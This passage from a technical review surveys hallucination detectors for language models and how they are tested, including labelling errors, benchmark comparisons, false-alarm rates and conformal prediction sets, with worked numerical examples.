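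Goldshtein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LOS-Net, built GURI to remove this limitation. GURI pairs each probability with a code for its token, a fixed list of 3,072 numbers. The detector now receives 0.4 with the code for "small" in one case and with the code for "huge" in the other. A small network turns each pair into a single number, and a transformer like LOS-Net's processes the sequence of these numbers. GURI splits every candidate with the same external tokenizer, so a word has the same code whichever model produced it.

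The table gives AUROCs with ten candidates per token. The open-weight columns are averages over Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B. The models answered HotpotQA and TriviaQA questions from memory, but received a passage with each question from Natural Questions.

| Dataset | Best simple score, open models | LOS-Net, open models | GURI, open models | LOS-Net, GPT-4.1 | GURI, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
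| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.701 |
| Natural Questions | 0.559 | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Average | 0.602 | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

GURI beat LOS-Net in all nine combinations of open model and dataset. On GPT-4.1, it clearly led on two datasets but not on TriviaQA.

It is less clear what GURI learns from the tokens. Its codes are random by default, so they don't indicate that "huge" is close in meaning to "big". Goldshtein and colleagues expected embeddings from a trained language model, which reflect such relationships, to work better, but the embeddings worked slightly worse in all nine combinations, although a difference in scaling makes the comparison imperfect. The mouse example therefore explains what the extra input makes possible, but the experiments don't show that GURI recognises synonyms. It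 may instead learn that certain alternatives often accompany wrong answers. In support of this, GURI did just as well when it received only the codes of the alternatives, and 0.005 to 0.03 worse when it received only the code of the chosen token.

The labels are another reason for caution, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of letters, even inside an unrelated word. A refusal usually counted as a hallucination. The open models also had to generate 100 tokens, and a match anywhere in that text counted as correct. A detector that receives token identities can learn such quirks more easily than one that receives only probabilities. The researchers also rescaled the open models' log-probabilities using the whole vocabulary, which a commercial interface would not allow. The GPT-4.1 results involve neither the forced length nor the rescaling, so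 they are the better guide for a grey-box user.

### Labels and transfer

Every trained detector needs answers labelled as correct or false. These labels are specific to the model that gave the answers, because another model gets different questions wrong. Moslonka and colleagues consider hundreds to thousands of labelled answers realistic for WEPR. GURI was trained on about 8,000 for each open model and dataset, and HALT on 60,000 in total. Training HALT takes only 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

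A HALT detector trained on one model did not work on another, so users can't avoid most of the labelling by reusing it. The score of the version trained on Llama's log-probabilities fell from 0.670 to 0.540 on those of Qwen 2.5-7B, and the score of the version trained on Qwen's fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's, about the level of random labelling. Shapiro and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models' uncertainty is distributed and how it changes around an error. The same design did work on eight models, from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, when they trained a separate detector for each.

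Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that LOS-Net did not beat the simple probability scores when it was moved to a new model or dataset without further training. After some extra training on labeled examples from the new data, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 changes of model and 15 of 18 changes of dataset. It also usually beat detectors trained from scratch on the same examples.

GURI's shared codes help it transfer to new models and datasets. The table gives Goldshtein and colleagues' results for the three open models, without further training. "Best simple score" is the best of several averages, minima and maxima, chosen using labelled data from the new model and dataset.

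| What changed after training | Best simple score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Dataset only, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Both model and dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dataset only, to or from Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Both model and dataset, to or from Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

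When GURI was trained on one model's answers and tested on another's, it beat the simple scores in 17 of 18 cases, though its advantage over them shrank by about half. The exception was a detector trained on Ministral's HotpotQA answers, which did no better than chance on Llama's (AUROC 0.50). The researchers could not explain why. A user without labeled answers from the new model could not notice such a failure.

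Results are worse in the last two rows. A detector trained on answers from memory was almost useless on answers based on a passage, and vice versa. This may be because uncertainty looks different when a model can copy from a source, but the comparison can't confirm that because the questions also changed. WEPR was trained on trivia and did well on the annual report, so a detector can sometimes carry over to document-based work, but the task there was to detect that the document was missing.

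### Replaying a text through a model

Most labelled collections contain text without log-probabilities, so researchers feed each finished answer through a model and record the probability it gives each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. If the same model wrote the answer and the prompt is unchanged, this recovers the original probabilities, apart from rounding, because each one depends only on the text before it.

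When a model scores an answer it didn't write, unfamiliar phrasing can look like an error, as could have happened when LLaMA scored GPT-3's passages. HUB's responses come from many sources, and HALT's main results come from replaying them through one model. Shapiro and colleagues argue that the replayed text was not very unfamiliar to Llama. The text's tokens had an average rank of 2.13 among Llama's candidates, and only 2% fell outside the top 19.

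Shapiro and colleagues also applied HALT, trained on replayed text, to answers that Llama had generated itself. The AUROC on five datasets was 0.90, 0.66, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.59, an average of 0.69, compared with 0.72 on HUB. HALT therefore has some value on a model's own answers, but the scores vary so widely that the average is a poor predictor of performance on a new task. The datasets also differ from those in HUB, so the small gap does not establish that replayed and original probabilities are interchangeable. Testing this directly would require new labels for a model's own answers to HUB's prompts, which they leave to future work.

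Replay allows a single detector to cover many models. Itkin passed every answer through the same small open-weight model, TinyLlama, whichever model had written it. When he left one of RAGTruth's six source models out of training, the AUROC on that model's answers fell by less than 4%. But in a single run, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.832 with text features alone, compared with 0.845 for the full detector, so this stability comes mostly from comparing answers with their sources. For a detector that relies on log-probabilities, the safest training data are labelled answers from the model it will monitor, with the log-probabilities saved when the model wrote them.

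## How the detectors are tested and how they compare

Different studies report very different results for the same score. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, but 0.55 when Pawar and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.4. The models and questions explain part of this gap, and the test procedure can explain more of it. The usual procedure has four steps:

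1. A model answers questions from a public dataset that supplies short reference answers.
2. A program or a judge model compares each answer with the reference and labels it as correct or as a hallucination.
3. Each detector gives every answer an uncertainty score.
4. The researchers compute the AUROC from the labels and the scores.

Each step of a test can mislead readers about how well a detector works. The questions, model and prompt determine how long the answers are and how many are wrong. Labelling mistakes can favour some detectors over others. Researchers may tune a detector on the same answers they use to test it. The AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but not how many false alarms a user should expect.

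### Labels based on word overlap

Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It is an F1 score based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of r words, the formula reduces to:

ROUGE-L = 2r / (n + r)

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29. A common rule treats any answer below 0.3 as a hallucination, so it wrongly flags this correct answer. A false answer can also pass. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Lyon" matches five of the six words and scores 0.83.

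Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much this matters. They generated answers to three question sets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and labelled each answer twice, with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three sets.

| Model and score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 |
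| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Word overlap made both scores look much better than they were on Mistral but barely changed the Llama averages. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to real search queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% fall because they divide the difference by the lower figure. Measured against the starting value, the fall is 31%.

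They also had three people check each of 200 Mistral answers. The people agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from the judge. This clearly favours the judge, though both figures would probably be higher for ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many cases in which the two methods disagreed.

### Answer length

ROUGE-L penalises long answers even when they are correct. In the data from Janiak and colleagues, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3. This is a serious problem when the detector's score also rises with length, as the negative total log-probability does. Suppose a model gives ten correct answers, five short and five long, and ROUGE-L labels the long ones as hallucinations. A detector that only counts words would then have an AUROC of 1, even though none of the answers is a hallucination.

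Janiak and colleagues showed the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no new claims. With four repetitions, the AUROC on the search queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Length bias may also be one reason G-NLL did much better with word-overlap labels than with a judge's labels.

Length carries some information about whether an answer is wrong, because a longer answer has more claims that could be wrong. With judge labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral. Semantic entropy did better on both, at 0.77 and 0.73. Perplexity scored 0.78 on Llama but only 0.64 on Mistral, where it did worse than length.

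The correlation between length and perplexity also differed by model. It was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral, so no single correction for length would suit both. A better check is to compare hallucinations with correct answers of similar length, as Shapiro and colleagues did for HALT.

### Errors made by judge models

Newer studies mostly use a judge model, and Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged their results over several judges. A judge avoids the crude errors of word matching but can still apply the wrong definition of a hallucination. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris", a judge that requires the reference to support every claim will label "Paris, which lies on the Seine" as a hallucination, even though the added detail is true and doesn't contradict the reference.

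Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. One person labelled 900 answers from three small open-weight models for factual correctness, checking outside sources when the reference was not enough. They labelled 401 answers as hallucinations and 499 as correct. A second person labelled 300 of the same answers and agreed closely with the first (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

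Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One prompt told the judge to check whether the reference supported the answer. Another told it to check whether the answer was factually correct, and stated that missing information is not a contradiction. The table shows the total errors of four judges over all 900 answers.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected, support prompt | Hallucinations accepted, support prompt | Correct answers rejected, factual prompt | Hallucinations accepted, factual prompt |
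|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the correct answers. It did much better with the factual prompt, so the support prompt caused most of these errors. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer errors than GPT-5.4 with the support prompt, which suggests that it applied the instruction less strictly. The factual prompt helped most judges, but it made Llama-3-8B accept most of the hallucinations.

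Valjakka and colleagues also removed the extra details from answers and repeated the test with the support prompt. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 53% to 23%, which confirms that true extra details were a major cause of the rejections.

Even the best judge in the table was wrong about 12% of the answers. If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of "hallucination" labels that belong to correct answers, and b the share of "correct" labels that belong to hallucinations. Then:

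measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

For Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual prompt, a is 0.136 and b is 0.115, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.72. Judge mistakes related to the detector's scores, for instance through answer length, can instead raise the measured AUROC. A test set therefore needs some human labels, both to estimate the judge's error rate and to see which kinds of answers it mislabels.

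### OpenHalDet: sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet because studies had tested their detectors on different models, prompts and datasets. The benchmark has 17 datasets. Eight are for question answering, from multiple choice to conversations, and the others cover document-based writing, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. In the tool-use task, the model must write the correct call to an external program.

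The comparison covers all 17 datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and seven of them on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. Of the sixteen detectors, three are text-only, five are grey-box and eight are white-box. All of them score the same answers, and those that need extra samples use the same five samples.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models with full results. The text-only method is the version of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions between an answer and the samples. SAPLMA, a white-box method, trains a classifier on hidden states. In this benchmark, P(True) has the model assess its answer before giving a verdict.

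| Method | Access | Question answering | Summaries | Tool use | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Text-only | 0.672 | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 0.615 | 0.531 | 0.601 | 0.599 |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.769 | 0.682 |
| P(True) | Grey-box | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.780 | 0.633 | 0.892 | 0.755 |

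Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all three tasks, by the widest margin on tool use. A tool call has a fixed format that leaves little choice of wording, so a low token probability there likely reflects uncertainty about the content. P(True) did better than in Fadeeva and colleagues' earlier tests, where it was often close to guessing. On question answering, it did best with the two Qwen models.

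No method did well on summaries. The summary column comes from a single dataset, and Li and colleagues report the sample size for only one model, which had 200 test answers. The 95% confidence interval for perplexity's score on that model runs from 0.50 to 0.66, so small differences in the column mean little.

The detectors ranked in a similar order on the seven datasets used with the 70-billion-parameter model. P(True) averaged 0.74, perplexity 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.62, while the best white-box method reached 0.80.

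#### Averages by access level

The average AUROC across all methods, datasets and the four models was 0.640 for text-only, 0.660 for grey-box and 0.664 for white-box detectors. Li and colleagues conclude that more access does not guarantee better detection. This is true, but a user chooses one method, and methods with the same level of access vary widely. The averages for individual white-box methods range from 0.587 to 0.755, so the best one performs well above the white-box average.

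Average scores can rank the access levels in the wrong order for a user choosing a single method. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, text-only methods averaged 0.702 and grey-box methods 0.684, but perplexity, a grey-box method, scored 0.760, higher than every text-only method.

The best white-box methods lead partly because they train on labelled answers from the benchmark's own datasets, while the grey-box scores use no labels. Li and colleagues did not include trained grey-box detectors such as LOS-Net, which beat the simple probability scores in the papers that introduced them. A fair test of how much access to hidden states helps would require training both kinds of detector on the same labels.

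#### Reasons for caution

The poor result for semantic entropy may partly reflect how Li and colleagues computed it. They used five samples instead of ten, and they describe weighting the samples by sequence log-likelihood without dividing by length, whereas Farquhar and colleagues did divide by length. Without that division, if two long answers have total log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets 99.995% of the weight, so the entropy is almost zero even if the answers disagree. This would help explain why semantic entropy was close to guessing with both Llama models on mathematics, where solutions are long.

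Length-normalised entropy, another grey-box method, has the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets for Qwen3-8B. This may be because the program scores the single answer when the log-likelihoods of the samples are missing. If so, the matching results provide no evidence about sampling.

The benchmark also uses the test answers to decide whether high or low values of each score indicate hallucination, which makes weak detectors look better. A detector with an AUROC of 0.45 is reported as 0.55, and none can fall below 0.5. One set of coding problems had only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. If about a third were hallucinations, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under this method, compared with 0.5 if the direction were fixed in advance.

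Finally, no human checked the labels, and GPT-4o-mini, which assigned them, was not among the judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested. It is instructed to accept an answer that matches the reference and reject one that adds "fabricated facts", so it has to decide whether a detail missing from the reference is fabricated.

### What each method costs

Li and colleagues measured running time with Llama-3.2-3B on one data-centre graphics processor and averaged it over four datasets. The times cover up to 100 answers, and the token counts exclude the original answer.

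| Method | Extra tokens generated per answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 seconds |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 11 seconds |
| P(True) | 68 | 174 seconds |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 224 | 441 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 444 seconds |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 seconds |

Semantic entropy took about a hundred times as long as perplexity, almost entirely because of the five extra samples. P(True) can be much faster if the model replies with a single token instead of first writing an assessment. The benchmark lists SAR at 5.1 seconds although SAR uses the same five samples, so that figure appears to leave out the time to generate them.

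Customers of a commercial service usually pay by the token, so the middle column is a better guide to their costs than the times. They would pay for the prompt again with each separate request. SAPLMA is fast once trained, but it needs hidden states and labelled answers, and its time in the table does not include labelling.

### Combining several scores

A user with labelled answers can combine scores instead of choosing one. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a weighted average of scores on six datasets of 1,000 questions each, sampling fifteen extra answers per question. They could compute token-probability scores only for Gemini 1.0 Pro, because their version of GPT-3.5 did not return the probabilities. For each dataset, they tuned the weights and the threshold on four fifths of the answers and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out.

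The table gives F1 scores for Gemini. Bouchard and Chauhan treat correct answers as the positive class, so the scores measure how well a method selects answers to keep.

| Dataset | Best text-only score | Best token-probability score | Tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
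| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The tuned average clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. This was a demanding comparison because the best single score differs between datasets and is known only after the test. For example, minimum token probability was one of the best scores on NQ-Open and one of the worst on GSM8K. The tuned average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets, so its main benefit is protection against choosing a bad score.

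High F1 values can be misleading here. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so keeping every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. On NQ-Open, where 28% were correct, doing the same would give 0.44. Both models are several generations old, so the weights and rankings may not carry over to current models.

The method of combining scores also has to suit the data. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining the scores with logistic regression, which did worse than most of the individual scores.

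### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

In the human-labelled set of Valjakka and colleagues, 45% of the answers were hallucinations. In many real uses the share is much lower, so a much larger proportion of the flagged answers are false alarms, even if the AUROC stays the same.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of which are hallucinations, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.75. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold and the shape of the score distributions as well as the AUROC. If the scores of hallucinations and correct answers follow normal curves of equal width, and the user sets the threshold so that the detector flags 20% of the correct answers, it raises 1,900 false alarms and catches about 54% of the hallucinations, or roughly 270.

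The detector flags 272 hallucinations and 1,900 correct answers. Only 12.5% of its warnings are right, or one in eight, and it misses 228 hallucinations. Among the answers it doesn't flag, 2.9% are hallucinations, compared with 5% before. Moving the threshold changes the balance:

| Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
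| 5% | 122 of 500 | 475 | 20% |
| 20% | 272 of 500 | 1,900 | 12.5% |
| 63% | 450 of 500 | 5,970 | 7% |

With π for the share of hallucinations, the share of warnings that are right is:

π × share caught / [π × share caught + (1 − π) × share of correct answers flagged]

If 45% of the answers were hallucinations, 69% of the warnings from the same detector at the same middle threshold would be correct. One correct warning in eight may be acceptable if each warning triggers a cheap automatic search, but not if the system withholds every flagged answer, since users would then lose a fifth of the correct answers.

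## How conformal prediction turns a score into a guarantee

The false-alarm figures for the imagined detector depend on an assumed shape for its score distributions, and users seldom know the true shape. Labelled answers can replace that assumption. In research, "calibration" can mean either rescaling a score into a probability of being right or choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below a chosen level. Split conformal prediction does only the second and doesn't change how the score ranks answers.

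### Rescaling a score into a probability

Temperature scaling applies the sampling temperature formula to the log-probabilities of existing answers. The user chooses the temperature T that gives the correct answers in a labelled sample the highest average log-probability. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.006 and 0.004, setting T to 3 changes them to about 0.62, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.10.

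In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested this on two post-trained 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais. Both were overconfident. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.24–0.49 to 0.04–0.07, depending on the model and language.

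The rescaled confidences did not always help find mistakes. On the Arabic questions, Jais had a calibration error of 0.04 after scaling, but most of its confidences were close to chance, and the gap between its two highest log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58.

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, notes that temperature scaling keeps the order of the candidates for one question. However, temperature scaling can change the order of confidences across questions. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on another. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.49 on the first question and 0.43 on the second, so the first question now has the more confident answer.

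Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never gives a higher-scoring answer a lower probability. Suppose five answers with confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method averages their outcomes, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few examples, the probabilities of 0 and 1 are too extreme.

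The Venn-Abers method shows how much such a fit depends on the sample. It adds the new answer to the labelled ones and runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new answer marked wrong and once marked right. For a new answer with a confidence of 0.7, the five examples give probabilities of 0.33 and 1. The theory guarantees that the probability fitted with the true label is calibrated. The user doesn't know which one that is, but more labelled answers usually bring the two probabilities closer.

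### The split conformal algorithm

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of a probability. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 0.1, and the method ensures that the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This probability is the coverage. The split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002, uses one part of the data to build the score and another to set the threshold. It has four steps:

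1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher the worse a candidate answer y fits a question x.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of n calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, put every candidate whose score is at or below q into the prediction set.

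With 99 calibration questions and an α of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The formula uses n + 1 because the new question counts as one more member of the sample. With 100 calibration questions, the 90th smallest score would guarantee only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the threshold is the 91st.

An error rate of 10% requires at least nine calibration examples. With nine, k is 9 and the threshold is the largest calibration score. With eight, k is still 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set must include every candidate. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for an error rate of 5% and 99 for 1%.

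The user must fix the score before looking at the calibration labels. Fitting a temperature requires separate labelled questions. Mariya used a quarter of the questions for the temperature, a quarter for the threshold and half for testing.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but independence is not necessary, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For example, questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed list are exchangeable, even though each draw affects what remains.

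The correct answer to each of the n + 1 questions has a score, although the user cannot compute the last score without knowing the correct answer. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the last score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1). If the last score were above the threshold, at least k calibration scores would be smaller and its rank would be at least k + 1. So whenever its rank is at most k, the correct answer is in the prediction set. The coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

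This argument holds for any sample size for which the threshold exists, and it requires no assumption about how the model works. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also gives an upper bound on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no scores are tied. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, coverage then lies between 90% and 91%.

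The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over both new questions and possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular calibration set can fall below 90%. If the questions are independent and the scores have no ties, coverage varies between calibration sets of 99 examples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Coverage can also fall below 90% for some kinds of question, or after the distribution of questions changes.

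### Applying it to a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice questions suit the method because the candidates form a short, complete list. The user gives the model the question and its options, then reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position. Dividing each probability by their total makes them add up to 1.

The simplest nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability of the option. Researchers call it LAC, after "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers". Suppose the calibration questions gave a threshold of 0.80, and a model assigns these probabilities to a new question:

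| Option | Probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.38 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| C | 0.09 | 0.91 | No |
| D | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |

The prediction set is {A, B}. A threshold of 0.80 means keeping every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The calibration data justify this cut-off because the correct option had a probability of at least 0.20 on about 90% of the calibration questions. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

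A set can also be empty. If the threshold were 0.30, an option would need a probability of at least 0.70, and none of these four reaches that. Empty sets occur mostly with accurate models, whose correct answers usually have low scores. Users can add the most likely option to an empty set, which can only raise coverage.

The option probabilities are easy to misread. Mariya found that Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter, so the Latin letters received only 48% of the probability on average. Adding the Arabic letters raised the total to 93% and changed the chosen option on 35% of the questions, but accuracy rose only from 0.297 to 0.308. Qwen put all the probability on the option letters when the prompt ended with one wording, and 26% when it ended with another.

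When an option is missing from the top-K list, a grey-box user can give it a probability of zero, as long as the same rule applies to the calibration questions. This changes the nonconformity score slightly, and the guarantee still holds because the proof covers any score. But if the correct option is missing on more than about 10% of the calibration questions, the threshold rises to 1 and every set includes every option.

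### Scoring by cumulative probability

LAC uses only the probability of the candidate itself. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the candidate:

s(x, y) = the sum of the probabilities of all options at least as likely as y

For the question above, the APS scores are 0.62, 0.87, 0.96 and 1.00. The calibration questions also need APS scores, so the APS threshold will differ from the LAC threshold. If the APS threshold is 0.90, the set is again {A, B}. Some versions also include the option at which the running total reaches the threshold, which would add C. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third version, which uses a random number to bring the coverage to exactly the chosen level.

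The difference between the two scores is clearer on a harder question. Suppose the probabilities are 0.46, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17. With the threshold of 0.80, LAC keeps only the first option, although the model gives it less than an even chance. The APS scores are 0.46, 0.65, 0.83 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps three options.

Angelopoulos and Bates write that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard questions too rarely and easy ones too often. APS aims to correct this, but produces larger sets. The proof that LAC's sets are the smallest assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, so with a real model it gives a reason to expect small sets but doesn't guarantee the smallest ones.

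APS sets can grow large when a model is usually confident and right. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99, that option's APS score is also 0.99. Many questions like this in the calibration set push the threshold close to 1, so the sets for questions where the model is less certain include almost every option.

### Why a poor score still gives valid coverage

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds even if the scores have no connection with truth. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a score that is random noise. Each option, right or wrong, then has a 90% chance of falling below the threshold. With four options, the sets reach their promised coverage but contain 3.6 options on average. A perfect score would give only the correct option. Set size should therefore be judged against 90% of the options, which is the average size an uninformative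 score produces.

Confident errors enlarge prediction sets more than other errors do. In Mariya's English test, Qwen gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99 on about 24% of questions, leaving less than 0.01 for the correct option. To cover 90% of questions, the threshold has to admit some of these correct options, so it also admits equally improbable wrong options on other questions. The sets averaged 2.5 of the four options, and a third contained all four. Temperature scaling reduced that share to a quarter but did not change the average size.

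If confident errors occur on a smaller share of questions than the permitted error rate α, the prediction sets for those questions can omit the correct answer without breaking the guarantee. A model that assigns probability 0.999 to a wrong option on 5% of questions may still have small sets and 90% coverage. On those 5%, the set will typically contain only the wrong answer. These errors fall within the permitted 10%, but conformal prediction cannot identify them.

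A better score is therefore the only way to get smaller sets at the same coverage. Token probabilities don't always provide the best score. Ashby and colleagues found that methods based on samples and other text-only signals tended to give smaller sets and coverage closer to the target than methods based on logits or log-probabilities, especially on open-ended tasks. They had expected the opposite. The methods came from studies with different tasks and settings, so this is weak evidence about which to choose for a given model.

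### The first tests on language models

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first such test on a language model. They gave LLaMA-13B four-option questions from 16 MMLU subjects and averaged its option probabilities over ten prompts. For each subject, they randomly assigned half the questions to calibration and half to testing, and repeated this 100 times.

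Average coverage reached the 90% target in every subject, but the sets were large. They averaged 2.4 options in marketing, where the model did well, and 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would reach the same target with sets averaging 3.6 options, so the logic sets were valid but almost uninformative. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the average to 1.6 options in marketing and 3.2 in formal logic, the same size that random scores would give.

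When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on computer science questions and tested it on business ethics questions, coverage fell to about 83%. The two sets of questions are not exchangeable, so the guarantee did not apply.

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used much larger samples. They prepared 10,000 questions for each of five tasks and set aside half for calibration. Every question had six options, but the last two, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. The table shows averages over the five tasks for four of the models, with a coverage target of 90%.

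| Model | Accuracy | LAC coverage | LAC set size | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 1.64 | 95.2% | 2.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.14 | 93.4% | 2.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 90.1% | 3.03 | 90.9% | 3.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 3.75 | 90.2% | 3.74 |

Falcon-7B was about as accurate as random guessing among the four answers, but it still reached its coverage target, with sets slightly larger than the 3.6 options that guessing would require. By contrast, Qwen-14B was already 91.5% accurate on reading comprehension. Its LAC sets averaged one option and contained the correct answer 91.6% of the time. Its APS sets for the same task averaged 2.47 options and contained the correct answer 98.8% of the time, well above the target.

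Ye and colleagues conclude that a more accurate model can be less certain, but part of their evidence depends on their decision to average results from two scores, LAC and APS. On commonsense questions, Qwen-14B was 14.5 percentage points more accurate than Yi-6B, yet its sets were larger when averaged across the two scores, at 2.02 options against 1.88. With LAC alone, its sets were smaller, at 1.01 against 1.53, so the ranking reversed only because of APS. The two extra options, which are never correct, also affect set size. InternLM-7B's sets on summaries averaged 4.47 options, more than the number that could be correct, so some must have included at least one of the extra two.

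Their comparison of conformal prediction with a rule that has no calibration step is more convincing. They computed the entropy H of the option probabilities in bits and used 2 to the power H as the set size. For InternLM-7B, both methods' sets averaged 3.4 options. Coverage of the entropy-based sets ranged from 83% to 96% across the five tasks, while conformal coverage stayed between 90% and 93%.

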